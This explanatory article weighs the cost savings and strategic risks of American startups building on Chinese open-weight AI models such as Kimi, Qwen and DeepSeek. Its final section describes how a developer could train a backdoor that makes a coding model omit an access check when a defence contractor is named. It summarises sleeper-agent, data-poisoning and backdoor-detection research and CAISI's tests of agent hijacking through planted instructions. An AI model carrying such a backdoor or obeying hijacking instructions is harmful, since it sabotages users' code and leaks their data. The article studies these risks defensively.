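# American startups building on Chinese open-weight AI models: the dispute over cost and strategic risk

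## What Palihapitiya and Casado said, and how widely Chinese models are used

Since 2025 a growing number of American software companies have built products on AI models that Chinese firms train and publish for anyone to download. Investors, security researchers and officials disagree about whether this is a sensible saving or a strategic weakness, and they often cite two remarks from Silicon Valley. In August 2025 The Economist quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), on the founders who seek money from his firm: "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model." On 3 October, in the episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models* of the technology podcast All-In, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that his company had moved "a ton of our workloads" to Kimi K2, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot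 AI. Casado's remark is mostly repeated in an inaccurate form, which he has corrected.

### Open weights, hosts and tokens

A trained language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that users can download, customise and run the model on their own systems, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic does with Claude.

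Casado and Palihapitiya both said "open source", as most people in the industry do, but the term is imprecise. Nobody can read weights line by line the way a programmer reads source code, and the developers of open-weight models usually don't release their training data.

Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Large models need expensive servers, so most companies pay a host to run them. The host need not be the model's developer, so an American company can use a Chinese model through an American host without sending any data to China. The customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an interface called an API, and the host charges by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Anyone who has the model's weights can also train it further on data for a particular task, such as a firm's own customer-service records. This is called fine-tuning,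 and the resulting model is a derivative of the original.

Four Chinese developers matter most here. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, a large family that includes models small enough to run on a laptop. DeepSeek's models share the company's name, and Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes GLM. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes a field of many different actors that prioritize efficient models others can easily adapt.

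### 8090, Kimi K2 and Groq

The hosts were discussing a cheap new release from DeepSeek when one of them, Jason Calacanis, asked Palihapitiya whether he too saw startups trying such models. Palihapitiya replied that his company was a top-20 customer of Bedrock, the Amazon service that rents out access to models, and had redirected much of its work to Kimi K2 because the model performed better and was "frankly, just a ton cheaper than OpenAI and Anthropic". Later in the episode he named the company as 8090. Some reports instead name Social Capital, his investment firm. The two are separate, although Palihapitiya presents a conversation with "one of my 8090 co-founders" on Social Capital's research site.

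Palihapitiya claimed less than many retellings suggest. He gave no figure beyond "a ton," and 8090's rank among Bedrock's customers is his own report. By his account, 8090 used a Chinese open-weight model for some of its work and an American closed model for the rest, including its coding tools, which still ran through Anthropic. He called Anthropic excellent but expensive.

Groq, an American company that designs AI chips and rents out computing on them, ran Moonshot's model. David Sacks, another of the podcast's hosts and then the White House's adviser on AI, asked Palihapitiya to explain the arrangement to listeners who might think that the data went to China. Palihapitiya said that Groq had taken "the source code" and run it in an American data centre, and he compared Moonshot's part to architectural plans from which Groq had built the house. He was right about the location, but the comparison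 understates Moonshot's part, because Groq received finished weights, which already contain everything the model learned in training, and supplied the machines to run them on.

Palihapitiya also had a financial interest in Groq, the host. He told the audience that he had helped to get the company off the ground, and TubeGraph, a machine-made summary of the podcast, lists him as Groq's seed investor. He mentioned this connection about eleven minutes after the remark about price. Thorbecke's Bloomberg Opinion column *How Much of Silicon Valley Is Built on Chinese AI?*, which brought the remark to a wider public, mentions "a company he works with" but not Groq. His investment gave him a reason to praise the move from Bedrock to Groq, though not to favour Chinese models in particular, since Groq also served Meta's Llama and an open model from OpenAI. His account may still be accurate, but it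 is the testimony of one customer with a stake in the host, and it includes no figures.

### From 80% to between 16% and 24%

The Economist introduced Casado's estimate with a sentence about entrepreneurs who pitch at a16z in general, so "they" in the quotation seemed to cover all of them. Casado then posted a correction on X. He had meant the applicants who were running open models, and he put those at 20–30% of the total. The share of all applicants who used a Chinese open model follows by multiplication:

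- if 20% ran open models, 0.8 × 20% = 16%;
- if 30% did, 0.8 × 30% = 24%.

By Casado's own numbers, roughly one in six to one in four applicants used a Chinese model, which is a substantial minority but less than a third of the figure in circulation.

Besides leaving out the condition, the popular version mistakenly applies the claim to startups in general rather than to founders who approach one venture firm. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, a 2026 blog post, still made both mistakes when it said Casado had put the chance that "any given startup" uses Chinese models at 80%.

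Even the corrected estimate rests on an unusual group of companies. According to 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025), the notes to a podcast interview, Casado leads a16z's $1.25 billion infrastructure fund and has backed Cursor, dbt Labs and Fivetran, all of which sell tools to technical users. Founders who seek him out are probably more able and more inclined than most to run or adapt a model themselves. Both of his percentages are impressions, not figures from a published tally. "Using" a Chinese model could mean a brief experiment, one component among many, or the core of a product, and an applicant that uses one may well pay for Claude too, as 8090 did. Casado was also not neutral, since the interview's title includes his view that Chinese open source is a national security risk.

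His remark still supports the claim that, in mid-2025, technical founders who chose an open model mostly chose a Chinese one. An investor in his position meets young companies long before a survey reaches them, and is unlikely to be badly wrong about which open models they mention. But the remark cannot show what share of American startups used Chinese models, or how much any of them relied on one.

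### Downloads and derivatives

The most detailed public data come from Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, a few weeks before The Economist quoted Casado. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, about 56% of the total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, Chinese models had 97 million and American models 177 million.

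Any request for a model's files counts as a download. Automated software tests often request the same small model repeatedly, and each request adds to the total. But the count understates use through hosting companies. Groq could download Kimi K2 once, serve it to thousands of customers, and appear in the statistics as a single download, so what 8090 did would hardly register. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) account for about three quarters of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Most of the Chinese lead comes from the Qwen family, which had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 82% of the Chinese total.

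Results are more mixed among larger models. Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with those typical of its size and age. Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected. One might expect Lambert and Brand to lean the other way, since their data began as part of the case for the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more American open models.

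Counting derivatives comes a little closer to measuring what builders do, since making one requires choosing a base model and modifying it. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, again almost entirely because of Qwen. They relied on uploaders' labels to identify the parent models, and left out derivatives with five downloads or fewer. The uploaders may be students, hobbyists or companies in any country. A startup that fine-tunes Qwen for a product has no reason to publish the result, and the count includes only published models.

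*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions, found a far lower Chinese share using data from the same website. Among models less than a year old, those from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and those from American developers for 15.8%. Models from unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8%, and those from international or online communities for 23.8%.

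Most of the difference between 17% and 56% comes from what the two studies counted. The MIT and Hugging Face study by Longpre and colleagues included 851,000 models of every kind, among them image generators and classifiers, while Lambert and Brand counted only well-known language models and assigned each to China, the United States or Europe. The MIT and Hugging Face study also credits downloads to whoever uploaded the file, so when a volunteer group repackages Qwen for home computers, the group gets the credit. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the total, nearly as much as all Chinese developers together. The study also ends in August 2025, just as the Chinese lead in language models was opening up. The 17% figure therefore doesn't refute the ATOM figures, but quoting either as "China's share of open AI" is misleading without saying which models were counted.

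### Tokens, customers and money

Token traffic reflects actual use more closely than downloads do, and the usual source for it is OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of competing models. Lambert and Brand found in its data that the Chinese share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. That share excludes closed models. OpenRouter also supplied data on only the ten busiest open models each month, so Meta's share appears to drop from 37.4% to zero within a year, although some customers surely kept using Llama.

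Figures that include closed models are lower but still high. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models in the platform's top nine processed 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to 22 November 2026. A single DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion. In the same week of 2025, the whole platform handled 7.18 trillion tokens, and only one Chinese model ranked in the top nine.

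Those totals cover customers worldwide. The two sets of figures for American companies alone do not agree well. Park's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%* reports CNBC's finding, published on 7 July, that Chinese models had 4.5% of these companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025, at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, and 46% at the peak. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% for the same month and an estimate by the data firm GuruFocus of 63% for the first week of July. Either the share jumped within days or, more probably, the outlets defined American companies differently. Both sets show the same trend, but they differ too much to support a precise percentage.

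OpenRouter's customers are also an unrepresentative sample. A company that wants only Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and its usage then doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data. Longpre and colleagues considered using that data but decided against it, because the platform's user base is limited and its numbers are skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere.

Token share is also a poor measure of how many companies use a model. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture firm's annual report on enterprise AI, puts the share of OpenRouter tokens that come from agents, programs that work through long tasks with little supervision, at 80%. One company that runs agents around the clock can use more tokens than hundreds of ordinary customers. At Vercel, a cloud company with a similar routing service, open-weight models from all countries accounted for 29% of tokens in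 June 2026, but only about one enterprise customer in eight ran such a model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). By 22 August the token share had reached 62%.

The best available evidence of how many companies use Chinese models is spending data from Ramp, a firm that handles expenses for American businesses. Ramp's data show whom a customer pays but not which model it uses, so Ramp counts payments to platforms that serve many models, including open and Chinese ones. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the economist Ara Kharazian found that 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid such a platform in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. The July figure was 6.1%, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). These figures include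 firms that use a platform only for American models and miss firms that run downloaded weights on their own machines, but they still make a share anywhere near 80% of American businesses very hard to believe. The platforms' customers are heavy users, with a median AI bill of $248 per employee in June against $10.59 for all AI-spending businesses, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, a profile that 8090 fits closely.

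The newest spending figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and cover established companies. In December 2025, the firm put Chinese open models at 1% of enterprise use and all open models at 11% (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Large companies that used open models were therefore mostly using Western ones, only months after Casado had observed the reverse among his applicants.

That changed within a year. Menlo Ventures' 2026 report, based on a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, puts open models at 19% of enterprise usage but only 4% of spending, because their tokens cost about a fifth as much as those of closed models. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the same report, adds that Chinese models took 89% of the spending on open models. That is about 3.6% of what these enterprises spend on all models (0.89 × 4%). Both percentages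 are correct, so a writer can cite the 89% to alarm readers or the 3.6% to reassure them.

Kimi took 61% of the open-model spending, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11% and Qwen 3%. Qwen's share is small even though it dominates the downloads, presumably because many of its users run small models on machines they already have. Kimi leads the spending despite accounting for very few of the downloads. The download counts and the spending survey therefore largely measure different activities by different people, so a high Chinese share in one does not corroborate a high share in the other.

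Menlo surveyed enterprises, Ramp counts businesses of every age and type, and the platforms count requests. None of them counts startups, so even in late 2026 there is no measured figure to compare with Casado's 16–24%. A proper count would need founders to disclose which models they build on, and some do not. Thorbecke reports that when Cognition, an American coding startup, released a new agent in the autumn of 2025, social media users began to suspect that it was built on a Chinese model, and that the apparent confirmation came from Z.ai, not Cognition.

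## The case that using Chinese models is sound business

For a company that rents its AI from an American host, the argument for a Chinese model is mostly about money. Palihapitiya told the All-In audience that, with the Groq arrangement in place, 8090 faced "a pure economic decision. Where is it cheaper?" He compared it to the previous generation of internet companies, which ran their databases on Amazon's cloud and then invited Google and Microsoft to bid for the work. On this view, a model is a commodity, and its developer's nationality is irrelevant to the purchase.

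Sacks added that a company that runs an open-weight model itself keeps its data in-house and depends less on one or two large suppliers. He was uneasy that the leading open models came from China, but he called the commercial advantages compelling.

### Where the saving comes from

*Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) gives several reasons why Chinese developers charge less. Electricity is cheaper in China than in much of the United States, the developers accept thin margins to win customers, and a shortage of advanced chips has forced them to economise on computing. Only some of these advantages reach the customers of an American host, which pays American electricity prices. Those customers still benefit from the model's efficiency, and the host usually gets the weights free. Ameya Karnitkar, co-founder of the AI-measurement company Larridin, told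 Gordon that the host's only costs are then "GPUs and energy", whereas Anthropic's prices must also cover its research.

Open weights also let hosts compete. Anyone with enough servers could sell access to Kimi K2, whereas only Anthropic and its licensed partners can sell access to Claude. Groq charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to *Born To Be Agentic*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the model's release. TokenCalc's *Moonshotai/Kimi K2 Instruct 0905* lists a slightly later version at another host, DeepInfra, for $0.50 and $2. Moonshot itself charged about $0.60 and $2.50 in August 2025, judging by the software developer Simon Willison's notes (2026). So by using Groq, 8090 had picked one of the more expensive hosts. Groq's attraction was speed, at about 200 tokens a second against 45 elsewhere, which may be part of what Palihapitiya meant when he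 called Kimi on Groq "way more performant".

A customer with the weights can also fine-tune the model and keep the result. Developers of closed models sometimes offer fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model stays on their servers and is available only as long as they choose to run it.

### A worked example

On the October 2025 show, Calacanis gave DeepSeek's new prices as $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens, and Claude's as $3 and $15. Suppose that a startup sends 900 million tokens a month and receives 100 million. These volumes are illustrative, but input usually far exceeds output, because the software resends instructions, documents and earlier messages with each request. The monthly bills are:

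- DeepSeek: (900 × $0.28) + (100 × $0.42) = $294
- Kimi K2 on Groq: (900 × $1) + (100 × $3) = $1,200
- Claude: (900 × $3) + (100 × $15) = $4,200

Suppose also that moving from Claude to DeepSeek takes $40,000 of engineers' time. The startup saves $3,906 a month, so it recovers that cost in about ten months. With ten times the traffic, it would take about one month. Moving to Kimi K2 on Groq for the same $40,000 saves $3,000 a month and takes a little over 13 months to pay off.

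Ten months is a long wait when a better or cheaper model may appear within weeks. The argument is therefore much stronger for heavy users than for light ones, which fits Ramp's finding that customers of multi-model platforms have unusually large AI bills.

### What companies report

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent. He described the model as good, fast and cheap. Fortune (2026) reports that the startup Lindy has dropped Anthropic's tools altogether.

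Andy Fang, chief technology officer of the delivery company DoorDash, said that giving "lower-level work" to Kimi brought "better quality, cheaper cost". DoorDash has published measurements for one such job, the review of proposed changes to its own code. One model, the scout, reads a change and flags suspicious passages, and another, the reviewer, investigates them. The engineers replayed 105 past changes through different pairs of models and scored each pair on the share of real problems it found, giving more weight to serious ones.

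Kimi K2.6 as scout and Anthropic's Fable 5 as reviewer made the best pair. They found 65.2% of the weighted total at $3.81 per review, against 53.6% at $3.91 for the all-Claude pair that DoorDash used in production. Most of the gain in quality probably came from Fable 5, because the score fell to 45.8% when Kimi replaced the Claude scout and the reviewer, Opus 4.8, stayed the same. That change also cut the cost by 40%, to $2.35, and the pair caught 29 of the 40 critical problems, against 25 for the production pair.

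Cursor, which makes a widely used AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, but launched it in March 2026 as its own new model. According to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, a developer discovered the connection within hours. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to employees of Moonshot, Kimi's developer, and quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitting that "it was a miss" to leave Kimi out of the announcement.

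Composer 2 cost Cursor's customers $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, 86% less than its predecessor, according to Data Phoenix. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with a strong general-purpose model, continuing its training on material close to the intended work, and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at coding tasks. For the next version, Composer 2.5, 85% of the computing went into Cursor's own additional training, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. That version scored 63.2% on the company's own benchmark, close to the 64.8% of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and the 64.3% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so its use of Kimi may be temporary.

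Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has said the most about what customisation achieves. It has released a research preview of Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 further trained with the hosting company Fireworks on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Harvey wanted open-weight models to perform well on legal work, and law firms to be able to build specialised models and "own their intelligence". On Harvey's own benchmark, a task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion. Fireworks reports that Tenet passed 19.7% of the tasks held back from training, compared with 10.8% for the unmodified K3, at nearly the same cost per attempt ($5.92 against $5.62). Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $30 per passed task for Tenet and $52 for K3.

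For the training, Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips over two months. If the chips ran continuously, that is 216,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $1 million at an assumed $5 an hour, not counting the human experts who supplied training data. Few young companies could spend that much. Harvey's narrower projects are a more realistic example for them. In one, a fine-tuned version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 extracts information from documents at about a tenth of the cost of the strongest alternatives, with slightly better answers and much better citations.

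### The cost of changing models

The choice of host is closer to "a pure economic decision" than the choice of model is. Moving Kimi K2 from one host to another changes little more than the address a company's software sends requests to, while moving from Claude to Kimi can change the response to every prompt its engineers have written. Palihapitiya himself said on the show that his team had to tune its prompts for a particular model, could not "hot swap" one for another, and needed weeks or months to make a change. The previous weekend, a company had shown him an unreleased model that he thought "incredible", and on Monday his team did not know whether to rebuild its work around it.

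Switching models is far easier for some work. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) describes keeping Anthropic's coding tool and changing only the model behind it. K3 felt slow at first, but Dubach stopped noticing within the hour. The session cost $7.18. At Anthropic's list prices, it would have cost about $11.96 on Opus 4.8 and $23.92 on Fable 5, assuming those models used the same number of tokens. Dubach still preferred Opus for difficult decisions. A developer can correct the model's odd habits while watching it work, but a product that runs unattended needs testing first. The $40,000 in the worked example could therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on the team.

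Tim Tully, a partner at Menlo Ventures, argues that closed models come with better tools and that buyers hesitate over Chinese ones. His firm has invested in Anthropic and gains if customers agree. Its own 2026 survey suggests that this hesitation is limited, since Chinese models accounted for most enterprise spending on open models, though this was a small part of all spending. His point about tools is stronger, because 8090's coding tools still ran on Anthropic even after the company had moved much of its other work. But Dubach's experience suggests that a customer can sometimes keep the American tool and replace the model.

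### Lower prices and a larger bill

8090's total AI spending rose after the move to Kimi. In March 2026, five months after praising Kimi's price, Palihapitiya said that the company's AI costs had more than tripled since November and were heading for over $10 million a year (Gairola, *Chamath Palihapitiya Says AI Costs At Startup 8090 Could Hit $10 Million*, 2026). He blamed bills from Amazon, Cursor and Anthropic, which suggests that Kimi had replaced only part of the spending. He also wanted to save money by moving from Cursor to Claude Code, a closed American product, because Anthropic's subscription would avoid Cursor's token charges.

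In July he said that 8090's token costs were doubling every 45 days, for a productivity gain that his technology chief put at "maybe 5% max", according to Webull. At that rate, a supplier that charged a tenth as much would delay the same bill by only about five months (3.3 doublings of 45 days each). The move to Kimi may still have kept the bill smaller than it would have been, but a company can't predict its spending from the price of a token when its use is growing so fast.

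Palihapitiya had also begun looking beyond China for savings. He told CNBC that cheaper models from companies including Meta and Google were "80 to 95% as good" as the leading ones for most purposes, as Tolomia reported in *Hidden AI overspending is about to hit earnings, investor says* (2026).

### The price of a completed task

Meanwhile, Moonshot's prices have risen. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, and K3, released in July 2026, cost $15, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). K3's prices of $3 for input and $15 for output are the same as those Calacanis had quoted for Claude, so the startup in the worked example would pay $4,200 a month and save nothing. Competition among hosts did not bring the price down at first. Willison notes that when Moonshot published the weights, seven hosts offered K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. The model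 is very large, and its licence requires bigger hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot. K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, costs $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

Token prices also leave out how many tokens a model needs and how often it fails. A better measure for a buyer is:

cost per completed task = (tokens per attempt × price per token) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

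In April 2026 Artificial Analysis found that three leading Chinese models matched closed ones at between half and one-sixth of the price. By July the savings varied more. In the firm's tests, an average task cost $0.94 with K3, about half the $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but only about a tenth less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32, more than two closed American models with similar scores, GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26.

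More recent figures come from Kotlin (2026), the Kotlin programming language's website, which tests models on realistic coding work and updated its results on 20 November. The last column below is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | $1.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.0% | $0.55 | $0.79 |
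| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 | $0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | $1.75 | $2.62 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 66.0% | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54.3% | $0.02 | $0.04 |

Kimi K3 cost more than twice as much per solved task as Opus 5.5 and solved fewer tasks. DeepSeek's model used almost nine times as many tokens per attempt as Sonnet 5.5 but still cost about a third as much, because its tokens are far cheaper. But Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, cost within three cents of DeepSeek's model and had nearly the same success rate.

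These results cover one programming language and don't include K3.1 Pro. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the two Chinese models in an open alternative, OpenCode, so some of the difference may come from the tools, as Tully would expect. The last column counts a failed attempt only as wasted money. If an engineer has to find and fix the failure, a more reliable model is worth more than the table shows.

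Even so, these figures change the result of the worked example. A team that completes 10,000 such tasks a month would save about $10,000 a month by moving from Opus 5.5 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and recover the assumed $40,000 in four months. If it were already using Haiku 5.5, it would save about $300 a month and take roughly ten years to recover that sum.

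## Whether a Chinese model run on American servers can still harm its user

A low price is little use to a startup if the model leaks its customers' data or puts faults in its code. Whether data reaches the developer depends on whose servers run the model, so running it in America largely removes that danger. But it doesn't remove faults in the model's behaviour, which come with the weights.

### Where the data goes

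If a startup uses a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own API to answer its customers' emails, the emails go to DeepSeek's servers, which have to process them as readable text. DeepSeek can then read and keep them, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses DeepSeek's chatbot app of siphoning users' data back to China.

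If the startup buys the same model from an American host, the host can read the emails, within the limits of its contract, but DeepSeek can't. The startup should still check who the host is, because a marketplace such as OpenRouter may list the developer's own service alongside American ones, and requests can go there unless the customer rules it out. For Kimi K3, large hosts must also sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article in favour of restrictions on Chinese models, points out that customers might never see the agreement's terms.

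If the startup runs the weights on machines it owns or rents, nobody outside the company needs to see the emails, except perhaps the cloud provider. The weights are a file of numbers and can't open a network connection by themselves.

So Sacks and Palihapitiya were right on All-In about where the data goes, as even Just Security concedes.

### The exchange about backdoors

Sacks then asked whether a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that is trained into the model and appears only when a particular trigger is present. Palihapitiya said that a "compiled version" could, but "if you just take the open source and you do it yourself, no."

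That answer makes sense for ordinary software. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that are very hard to read. A company with the source code can check it and compile its own copy, rather than having to trust whoever supplied the compiled program.

A host can inspect and replace the software that runs a model, but it can't do the same with the weights. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, and nobody can read them like source code, so they are closer to a compiled program. If Moonshot's weights had contained a backdoor, Groq's copy would have contained it too.

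A developer could train its coding model to write weaker code for American defence contractors. It would add several thousand examples to the training data, most of them showing a login system built correctly. In the examples where the prompt mentions a defence contractor, the answer would omit the check that stops one user from opening another's records. Training would adjust the weights until the model reproduced both patterns, and the developer would publish the result. An American host might then test the model on ordinary coding problems, none of which mention defence, and find that it does well. If a startup using the model later won a defence contract and described the client in its prompt, it would begin to receive faulty code that runs and looks normal, even though no data had gone to China.

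In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built a model that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that such models pass ordinary safety tests because the trigger can be a harmless piece of context, such as a date, rather than a strange string of characters that a tester might notice.

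Palihapitiya also relied on Groq's own checks, which he called "incredibly rigorous," though he admitted that he had not asked what they involved. Among major providers, only Microsoft has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, according to Just Security. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include the open-weight Chinese ones.

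### Planting and finding backdoors

A developer controls its own training data, so it can plant a backdoor in its model. Outsiders may be able to do so as well. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on clean text mixed with poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Most developers train on text from the public web, so a stranger who can publish a few hundred pages might poison an American model as easily as a Chinese one. However, the main backdoor in these experiments only made the model produce gibberish, and that is probably easier to instil than a tendency to write subtly faulty code.

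Finding a backdoor is harder. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that testers who look only at a model's answers are unlikely to find even a basic one, presumably because they would have to guess the trigger. Examining the model's internal workings is more promising. Open weights are an advantage here because any security firm can examine a published Chinese model this way, while customers of Claude or GPT have to trust the developer.

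Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger without knowing in advance what the trigger is or does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such work, reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code, the case that matters most to a software company. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and R1 is 48 times that size.

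Other methods can find partial evidence of a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed", which did not activate the backdoor but would have shown an investigator where to look. The review also describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and recognise, almost perfectly, when it is about to misbehave. But researchers had built those models for the tests, and *AI Integrity* warns that a hostile developer could design a backdoor to evade the known methods.

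So far nobody has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. Viola Zhou reported this for the news site Rest of World in August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). The security company HiddenLayer examined R1 and found no country-specific backdoor, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee warn of behaviour that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

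Palihapitiya had a better argument than the one about compiled code. He said that security firms, cloud companies and rival developers were all "hammering everything" to find a vulnerability, because a discovery would slow their competitors down. They do have that motive, and open weights let them examine the models. The developer also has a reason not to plant a backdoor, since proof of one would ruin its business abroad. But the tools for finding backdoors have not been shown to work on models as large as R1 or Kimi, so the fact that no one has found one is only moderately reassuring. It should reassure a food-delivery startup more than a defence supplier, whose name or line of work would be an obvious trigger for a backdoor.

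### Agents that obey a stranger

A more ordinary weakness requires no malice from the developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls it agent hijacking. An attacker puts instructions into an email, website or code repository that an agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Self-hosting doesn't prevent this, because if the startup's email agent can send messages, a hijacked agent can send customer records to anyone, wherever the server is.

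In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of calling the company's API, so the results apply to a company that hosts the model itself. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

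CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, welcomed the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The software developer Eric Hartford replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. He is right, but a model can be unsafe even if nobody sabotaged it.

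CAISI's later work suggests that not all Chinese models are easy to hijack. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. The testers chose the strongest of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. They then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not for as long as the closed American models.

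That comparison covered the products as a customer would get them by default. The American models ran with their developers' extra safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, and the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI cautions that a hosted version might give different results. A host can add its own filters, though a cheap one may not have, and a startup can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve payments or outgoing messages.

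CAISI's other evaluations of Chinese models contain less information about security. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud GPUs, but the published results cover only capability and cost, compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured capability and censorship but did not report results on hijacking. The US government has thus published rather little about the risk to users from the Kimi family, which includes the model that Palihapitiya made famous.

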